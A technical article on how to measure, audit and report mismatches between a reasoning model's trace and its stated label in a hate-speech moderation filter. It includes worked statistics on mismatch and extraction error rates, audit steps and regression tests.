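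The order of the reasoning trace and the evidence also affects the answer. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write a trace from one version of a passage, then swapped in a version with a different answer. The model either continued from its own thinking or received the trace followed by the new passage in a separate request. With the separate request, the three models followed the new passage 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points more often. For gpt-oss-20b on one dataset, the rate rose from 24.0% to 78.0%. In two of the three models, most of the difference came from whether the trace or the passage was last.

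These conflicts were artificial, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary mismatches. But in moderation the post corresponds to the passage, so a request that shows the trace first and the post last may lead the model to judge the post again. Its answer would then be a poor measure of t.

### What the model meant and what it declared

Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from the one the model explicitly gave. If the extra call returns "not hateful" in the bus example, it has probably recovered the intended answer, but it has also replaced the label the model gave, which improves the score and hides the mismatch.

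Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the measurement. A researcher who wants to know what a model can work out should try to recover the intended label. Failing to count a correct answer because it has an unusual format, or because the model wrote the wrong letter at the end, would understate the model's ability.

A platform that acts on the declared label needs to know how often that label is right. If it tested its filter with Answer Regeneration but ran it with an ordinary rule, the test would overstate the filter's accuracy, by 5 points if the gap were as large as Qwen3-32B's. If the platform also makes the extra Answer Regeneration call for every live post, it acts on the regenerated label and should report the higher score. It should still save the declared label so it can tell how often the extra call changed it.

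### What accuracy can reveal

A platform might hope to detect mismatches by comparing the accuracy of the two labels. Let A_t be the accuracy of the trace-supported label, A_s the accuracy of the stated label and D the mismatch rate. Suppose that out of N items, only the trace-supported label is right on b of them and only the stated label is right on c. Items where both are right or both are wrong affect the two accuracies equally, so

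A_t − A_s = (b − c) / N

If only one of the labels is right, they must differ, so D is at least (b + c) / N. The difference between b and c can't be larger than their sum, and therefore

|A_t − A_s| ≤ D

The gap in accuracy between the reasoning and the final labels is the minimum share of posts where the two disagree, but a small gap doesn't show that they rarely disagree. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 posts with two possible labels.

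| Result | Posts | Do t and s differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | no |
| Both wrong | 70 | no |
| Only the trace-supported label right | 42 | yes |
| Only the stated label right | 38 | yes |

The trace-supported label is right on 892 posts (89.2%) and the stated label on 888 (88.8%). The labels disagree on 80 posts (8%), but the accuracies differ by only 0.4 points because the two kinds of mismatch almost cancel out.

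With two labels, the accuracies also set an upper limit on D. The trace-supported label is wrong on 108 posts and the stated label on 112. If no post were in both groups, there would be 220 mismatches. The accuracies alone therefore limit the mismatch rate only to between 0.4% and 22%, which is too wide a range to be much use. With more than two labels, t and s can both be wrong and still differ, so the true rate could be higher than (b + c) / N.

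The cancellation can hide a large change in what the filter does. Suppose the 42 posts are harmless and the 38 are hateful. The stated label is then "hateful" on all 80, while the trace supports "not hateful". If the platform switches from the stated label to the trace-supported one, accuracy rises by 0.4 points, but the filter stops removing 80 posts, 38 of them hateful.

The same inequality applies to any two sets of labels for the same items, so the best rule and Answer Regeneration must have recorded different answers for at least 5% of Qwen3-32B's MMLU responses. The mismatch rate could still be below 5%, because the rule may have misread the stated label.

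### Better answers from the middle of a trace

Some methods deliberately set aside the model's stated answer. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) split a reasoning trace wherever the model wrote a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They had the same model continue from the end of each piece to a new answer, then recorded the most common one. In one example, the original response ended with 50, but most of the continuations reached the correct answer, 96.

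Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open models on two years of AIME, a high school math competition. Accuracy rose by up to 13.33 points on the 2024 problems and up to 10 points on the 2025 problems, but it also fell twice, by 6.66 and 3.33 points. Each year has 30 problems, so the largest gain was four problems and the largest drop was two. The researchers write that they never saw the most common answer replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but the two drops in accuracy mean this must have happened.

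Part of the improvement may come from the extra tokens. The original response was limited to 8,192 tokens, and each continuation allowed up to 8,192 more. On hard problems, some of the original responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

The method produces a better answer by departing from the one the model declared. The recorded answer isn't quite t either, because it comes from a vote among new continuations of the reasoning. This is fine for solving math problems. If a platform used the method on posts and saved only the winning label, it would have no record of what the model first declared or how divided the continuations were. That division is useful to know about because the answers varied more on problems where the original answer was wrong.

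A correct answer often appears partway through a trace. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had models answer after each step of their reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3 got 55.8% right at the end of its trace. It would have got 77.9% right if it had stopped as soon as it had the correct answer, but stopping there requires already knowing the correct answer.

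Without the reference label, taking an earlier answer can make results worse. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until it had given the same answer four times in a row. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue. So the model may have had good reason to abandon an answer in the middle of a trace, and we can't assume that a script that extracts that answer has found what the model meant.

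### Keeping both labels

Each of these steps hides a mismatch because the file has only one place for a label. A platform can fix this by storing t and s separately and recording how it chose e. For the bus post, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Full response | saved unchanged |
| Trace-supported label (t) | not hateful |
| Stated label (s) | hateful |
| Extracted label (e) | hateful |
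| Source of e | stated label, first attempt |

If the model declares no answer, s should stay empty, because filling it from the trace would record an agreement that didn't exist. Both t and s should allow the value "several answers", and every retry or voting sample should have its own row. *ScopeBench* treats missing labels in a similar way. When three models gave unreadable responses, it queried them again, still got nothing readable, and kept those items as "unknown".

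The platform can still choose e by any rule, such as acting on the stated label, making an extra call or taking a vote, because the original labels remain in the file. If it later changes the rule, it can compare the old and new decisions post by post.

Disagreement between t and s can then be counted and acted on. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that combines this disagreement with how much repeated answers agree. If the answers agree but the reasoning is faulty or does not support them, the scheme flags a possible hidden failure. If the reasoning is sound but the answers vary, it flags a possible problem with extraction or token sampling. The paper describes a plan for testing the scheme but has no results yet.

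A person or a second model, such as one used for re-elicitation, has to determine t, so some of the disagreements will be false alarms. In the example of 1,000 posts, suppose the platform identifies all 80 mismatches correctly and sends them to moderators, who decide every case correctly. Accuracy would rise from 88.8% to 93.0%, compared with only 89.2% if the platform switched to the trace-supported label. The other 70 errors would remain because the reasoning and the stated label agree on the wrong answer for those posts.

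## How to audit an extraction pipeline

Storing t and s in separate fields helps only if both fields are accurate. In an audit, people read a sample of the responses and compare the labels they find with the ones on file. For a moderation filter, an audit could have seven steps:

1. Save every raw response, with the reason it ended and the version of each component.
2. Freeze the saved responses and run at least two extractors on them.
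3. Sort the responses into three groups: the extractors agree, the extractors disagree, or at least one of them finds no label.
4. Draw a random sample from each group.
5. Have people record t and s for each sampled response without seeing e or g.
6. Assign each failure to the reasoning, the declaration, the extraction or the reference label.
7. Repair the extractor, test it on fresh responses, and keep the old failures as permanent tests.

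### Saving the evidence

The raw response is everything the model wrote, including the trace and any tags, before a script cleans it. The stop reason shows whether the response ended naturally, reached the token limit, hit a stop sequence or failed with an error. Verma also recommends recording the exact versions of the model, prompt template, dataset, extractor and scoring rule, along with the sampling settings and the software that runs the model. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, will reveal any later change to the raw responses. He suggests an automatic check that rejects a run if a field is missing or if a version has a name like "main", which can point to different files over time.

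Recording the software used to run the model is worthwhile because it affects the text. Verma found that changing only the attention backend, the code that performs one of the model's central calculations, altered the output for 39% to 55% of prompts. He also cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on school math varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it. If a platform loses its responses, rerunning the same prompts may not reproduce them.

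### Re-scoring or generating anew

Re-scoring the frozen responses isolates the effect of a new extractor, missing-label policy or scoring rule. Changing the prompt, token limit or sampling settings requires generating new responses, which Berriche and colleagues call re-generation. Re-generation shows the total effect of the change, but it can't reproduce the old text exactly, and a hosting company may update a model without renaming it.

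An experiment by Berriche and colleagues shows why re-scoring old responses is sometimes not enough. The paper on a cybersecurity benchmark specified random sampling, but the benchmark's script in effect always chose the most probable token. When they generated new responses with the paper's settings, Primus-Merged's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 57.2%, largely because it followed the answer format more often. Running a new extractor on the old responses could not have shown this. Of the 500 answers, 274 changed between right and wrong, and the net gain of 200 means that 237 became right and 37 became wrong.

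If the prompt and the extractor have both changed, an auditor can separate their effects by applying the same extractor to the old and new responses, then comparing two extractors on the new responses. Berriche and colleagues did this with ten models and compared their rankings before and after each change, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. On the AthenaBench benchmark, the correlation was 0.34 when only the responses changed and 0.99 when only the extractor changed, so nearly all the reordering came from the new responses. On another benchmark, SECURE, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.58, so the extractor had the larger effect.

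An audit should start by re-scoring the existing responses, which requires no new ones from the model under test. Generating new responses makes sense if the stop reasons show that many responses ended early, or if the prompt itself caused unreadable answers.

### Why agreement between extractors is not enough

The extractors should read different parts of the response, because two rules that both read the last line will make many of the same mistakes. A platform's production extractor, the one its live filter uses, might take the label after "Label:", while the comparison extractor could take the last label mentioned in the trace. The two will disagree if the trace concludes that the bus post is not hateful but the response ends with "Label: hateful".

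The two extractors can also agree when the trace conflicts with the stated label. Suppose the trace reads, "The slur makes this post look hateful. But the writer is objecting to it, and the policy allows that," and the response then ends with "Label: hateful". Both extractors record "hateful" because the trace never uses the words "not hateful". A person would see the contradiction at once, but only if someone reads responses on which the extractors agree.

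Medical researchers have had the same problem with discrepancy analysis, in which patients take two imperfect tests and only those with conflicting results take a third. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that researchers typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* lists the method as an example of verification bias, which can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some patients, who do not represent the rest.

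Some checks of language model scores have a similar gap. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a researcher read responses that the script had scored as wrong or unreadable, and found extraction errors in 17 of 1,280. The rate is low, but this check can't detect accidental successes, in which the script records a correct answer that the model didn't give. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) reduces this risk by checking 300 routine outputs as well as 1,022 flagged ones.

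Hard cases are still useful, as long as the auditor doesn't treat them as typical. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) keeps a stress audit of 550 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones, separate from a representative audit of 288. An auditor can achieve something similar in one audit by dividing the responses into groups, sampling each group separately, and weighting the results by group size.

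### Reading without the answers in view

To record t, a reviewer reads the post, the policy and the trace, with the final answer removed. A different reviewer reads the end of the response and records s. Both reviewers need the options "none" and "several answers", and the first also needs "inconclusive". Neither reviewer should see e, which might influence what they find, or g, which might tempt them to correct the model.

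*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, used a less strict method. Three annotators saw the response, the extracted answer and the correct answer together. They marked whether the extracted answer matched the response, then judged correctness from the full response and again from the extracted answer. This separates extraction errors from the model's own errors, but it doesn't measure t, and annotators who can see the correct answer may read an unclear response more generously.

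At least two people should read some of the same responses independently. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labeled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's or the model judge's labels. On one question the two experts had a kappa of only 0.54, about the same as the 0.52 between the judge and a person, so the question itself was probably difficult. Berriche and colleagues gave two annotators written guidelines for 120 difficult extraction and grading cases, and the annotators had a kappa of 0.93. Reviewers of a moderation filter will probably agree more often about s, which they can usually copy from the page, than about t, which they have to infer. A third person can settle disagreements, but the audit should report how often the first two agreed.

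### Assigning each failure to a cause

Once the reviewers have finished, a program can compare the four labels.

| Comparison | Cause | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| e differs from s | extraction | the script |
| s differs from t | declaration | the answer format, the prompt or the model |
| t differs from g, and g is right | reasoning | the policy wording, the prompt or the model |
| t differs from g, and g is wrong | reference label | the dataset |

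A response can have more than one fault. If the trace on the bus post supports "hateful", the declared label is "not hateful" and the script records "hateful", then the reasoning, declaration and extraction have all failed. An audit that stopped at the first fault would find only the script's error.

If a response has no stated label, the stop reason helps identify the cause. If the response hit the token limit, the settings are probably at fault. If it ended naturally, the model failed to declare a label. If reviewers found a label that the script missed, the error is in the extraction.

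When t, s and e all agree but differ from g, either the model or the reference label could be wrong, so a new reviewer should apply the policy to the post without seeing g or the response. The disagreement alone doesn't show that the reference label is wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions where most models disagreed with the reference answer, and an automated checker searched for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed that the reference answer was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and rejected the suspected error in 653 (65.4%).

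### A worked estimate of the mismatch rate

Suppose a platform audits 10,000 responses. Reviewers read 500 of them and find these mismatches between t and s:

| Group | Responses | Read | Mismatches found | Estimated mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractors agree | 9,400 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 188 |
| Extractors disagree | 450 | 150 | 75 (50%) | 225 |
| No label from at least one | 150 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 15 |
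| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 94 | 428 |

The reviewers found mismatches in 94 of the 500 responses they read, or 18.8%. That figure is far too high for the whole set, because they deliberately read a large share of the difficult responses. The estimate has to weight each group by its size. If W is a group's share of all responses and p is the mismatch rate in its sample, then

mismatch rate = sum of W × p = 0.94 × 0.02 + 0.045 × 0.50 + 0.015 × 0.10 = 4.28%

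The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. With n responses read in each group, it is

standard error = √(sum of W² × p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. The agreement group accounts for 96% of the variance (the square of the standard error), because each mismatch found there represents 47 responses. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because the reviewers read every response in the smallest group and a third of the disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each group's term by 1 − n/N, where N is the size of the group. Here the correction lowers the standard error only to 0.93 points.

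The usual 95% interval for the overall rate, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 2.4% to 6.1%. But four mismatches are too few for a symmetrical interval to work well. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, is 0.8% to 5.0% for the agreement group, or about 73 to 473 mismatches. Adding the 240 estimated in the other groups gives an overall rate of 3.1% to 7.1%. This range leaves out the much smaller uncertainty about the disagreements.

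An estimated 44% of the mismatches (188 of 428) are in responses where the extractors agree. If the platform had checked only disagreements and missing labels, it would have found a mismatch rate of 2.4% and had no reason to suspect there were more.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a way to label e-commerce data with language models, reports a similar pattern. The error rate was an estimated 2.37% in the agreement group, which had 88.9% of the items, and 66.8% in the disagreement group, which had the other 11.1%. The overall rate was 9.5%. After an expert corrected the disagreements, the estimated overall rate fell to 2.1%, with all the remaining errors in the agreement group. That figure assumes the expert made no mistakes, which was impossible to check with only one annotator.

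The platform could get a more precise estimate from the same 500 readings by making each group's sample proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), which minimizes the standard error. That means reading about 415 responses from the agreement group, 71 disagreements and 14 with a missing label, which would lower the standard error to about 0.71 points. The agreement group gets most of the readings because of its size, even though *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where an automatic rater predicts human ratings well. The original split still has an advantage for a platform that wants to repair its extractor, because reviewers see many more failures.

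Reviewers also make mistakes, and the correction for a model judge's errors works for people too. If reviewers wrongly see a mismatch in 1% of consistent responses, about half of the 188 mismatches estimated in the agreement group are false alarms. A second reviewer should reread the four cases and some of the other 196 from that sample, because rereading only the four could remove false alarms but would not find missed mismatches.

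### Errors of the production extractor

The same 500 readings show how often the production extractor is wrong. It is wrong when e differs from s, when it misses a label, or when it records one though the model gave none.

| Group | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors agree | 2 of 200 | 94 |
| Extractors disagree | 60 of 150 | 180 |
| No label from at least one | 90 of 150 | 90 |
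| Total | | 364 |

The estimated error rate is 3.64%, with a standard error of about 0.69 percentage points. About a quarter of the errors are in the agreement group, where both extractors recorded the same wrong label.

The platform should report this rate separately from the 4.28% mismatch rate. Adding them gives 7.92%, but that counts a response twice if it has both problems. The share with at least one problem could be anywhere from 4.28% to 7.92%, and the reviewers would have to count the responses directly to find the exact figure.

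Extraction errors and mismatches also need different fixes. A perfect extractor would eliminate the 364 errors but leave all 428 mismatches. It could even lower the filter's accuracy, because some of the errors may have replaced a wrong stated label with a correct one from the trace. Neither rate is the share of posts the filter gets wrong, since the recorded label can be right despite a mismatch or an extraction error.

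### Repairing and retesting the extractor

An engineer can use the failures from the audit to write a better rule, then run the old and new versions on all 10,000 frozen responses. Verma recommends counting the labels the new rule corrects and the labels it spoils, as well as the net change. Suppose it corrects 280 and spoils 20. Errors would fall from an estimated 364 to 104, but the 20 new ones should still be checked for a shared pattern. For example, they might all be posts that quote a slur.

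Reviewers should also test the new rule on responses that weren't used to design it, including some from any new model or prompt the platform plans to use. If they find no errors in a random sample of 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Berriche and colleagues found no errors in a random sample of 80, so the true rate there could still be as high as 3.7%.

Every failure the audit finds can become a regression test, a saved example with a known result that the extractor must get right after any future change. For the bus post, some useful tests would be:

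| Response text | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Label: \*\*Not hateful\*\* | not hateful |
| The options are "hateful" and "not hateful". Label: Hateful | hateful |
| Label: Not hateful. A slur aimed at someone would be hateful. | not hateful |
| Label: hateful. Label: not hateful. | several answers |
| The slur could make this post hateful, but (token limit reached) | none |

The platform should run these tests whenever it changes the extractor, and add new ones when a different model or prompt produces a new kind of ending.

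### A real repair: Korean answers in BenchHub

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gives an example of such a repair. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in 10 languages, and tests open models in English and Korean. The prompts told the models to box their final answer with a mathematical typesetting command. Extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. These failures counted as wrong answers.

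The researchers improved the Korean extraction rules and re-scored all the stored responses. These three models changed the most:

| Model | Failed before | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.99% | 1.14% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.77% | 14.81% |
| OLMo-3-32B | 12.64% | 9.28% |

They then read ten of the remaining failures for each model, 160 in all. Only two contained a valid answer that the extractor had missed. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or gave no answer. The new rules therefore seem to miss few valid answers.

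The check covered only the remaining failures and not the answers that the new rules had recovered, which included nearly all of Gemma-3-4B's Korean answers. It therefore could not have revealed whether a rule had picked up a letter from the middle of an explanation. Reading a sample of the recovered answers could have exposed such errors.

The reported figures also conflict. Another table in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* shows that neither the box nor the rules yielded an answer for 43.40% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses and 46.90% of OLMo-3-7B's. These figures may come from an earlier version of the rules. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on Korean social intelligence questions is listed as 6.0%, compared with 69.9% for the 12-billion-parameter version, so that table may also predate the repair.

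Model rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new orders. The researchers reasonably conclude that extraction was not the main reason rankings differed between Korean and English. But a weak model can gain many points yet overtake only one or two others, so a stable ranking doesn't mean the scores were accurate.

### What to report

Berriche and colleagues found that 44 of 72 settings in the benchmarks they audited were missing from the documentation or contradicted by the released code. They recommend a "pipeline card" for each task, in a form that both people and programs can read. For a classifier, the most important items are:

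- **The extractor's code and version.** A description such as "we extracted the label with patterns" isn't enough to repeat the result. If the extractor is a model, its prompt and settings belong here too.
- **The parse rate for each model and each reference class.** An overall rate of 98% could hide a rate of 80% on hateful posts.
- **The policy for missing labels.** Readers need to know whether the script counts them as wrong, leaves them out, sends them to a person or records a default.
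- **The mismatch rate with its interval.** The report should also give the number of responses people read in each group, how often the reviewers agreed, and the extraction error rate as a separate figure.
- **Accuracy under each defensible rule.** If two reasonable people could disagree about whether to count a missing label as wrong, the report should give both scores.

Prior use doesn't make a rule defensible. For example, a search for "hateful" that also matches "not hateful" has a bug, so its score should be left out of the range. It is best to choose the main rule before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer could pick the one that favors their own model.

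### What to do with a mismatched post

An audit estimates how many mismatches a live filter will produce, but the platform still has to decide what to do with each one. Suppose the platform handles 10,000 posts a day with the same 4.28% mismatch rate. It checks every response with a model judge that catches 90% of mismatches and wrongly flags 5% of consistent responses. The judge will flag about 864 posts a day, of which only about 385 will be real mismatches.

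The simplest option is to act on the stated label anyway. This adds no delay, but if that label is wrong in half of the mismatches, the platform will knowingly make about 193 wrong decisions a day among the posts the judge flagged. With two possible labels, switching to the trace-supported label would correct those 193 decisions but make about as many correct ones wrong.

Asking the model again requires one extra call for each flagged post. A fresh run produces a new trace and may avoid a slip, but a model that tends to choose "hateful" when it sees a slur will probably do so again. Verma suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total computing cost divided by the number of items that meet a fixed standard. That total would include the extra calls and the judge's calls. He recommends using this measure only after a system has met its minimum requirements for quality and speed.

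Sending the post to a person is usually the most reliable option and the most expensive. At two minutes each, 864 posts would take about 29 hours of work a day. If the stated label is wrong in half of the real mismatches and 5% of the false alarms, it is wrong in about a quarter of the flagged posts. Review is then worthwhile if a wrong decision costs more than four times as much as a review, assuming the reviewer gets it right.

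The harm from a mistake may differ between labels. Wrongly removing the bus post silences someone who was objecting to abuse, while wrongly leaving up a threat could put its target in danger. The platform also has to decide what to do with a post while it waits for review. It could leave the post up if the trace supports "not hateful" and the label is "hateful", but hide it if the trace describes a threat and the label is "not hateful".

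The platform could combine these options by asking the model again first and sending a post to a person only if the new trace and label still conflict. If that settled 600 of the 864 flagged posts, the remaining 264 would take about nine hours to review. People should still read a random sample of the 600, because a model can resolve a contradiction by changing its reasoning to fit the wrong label.
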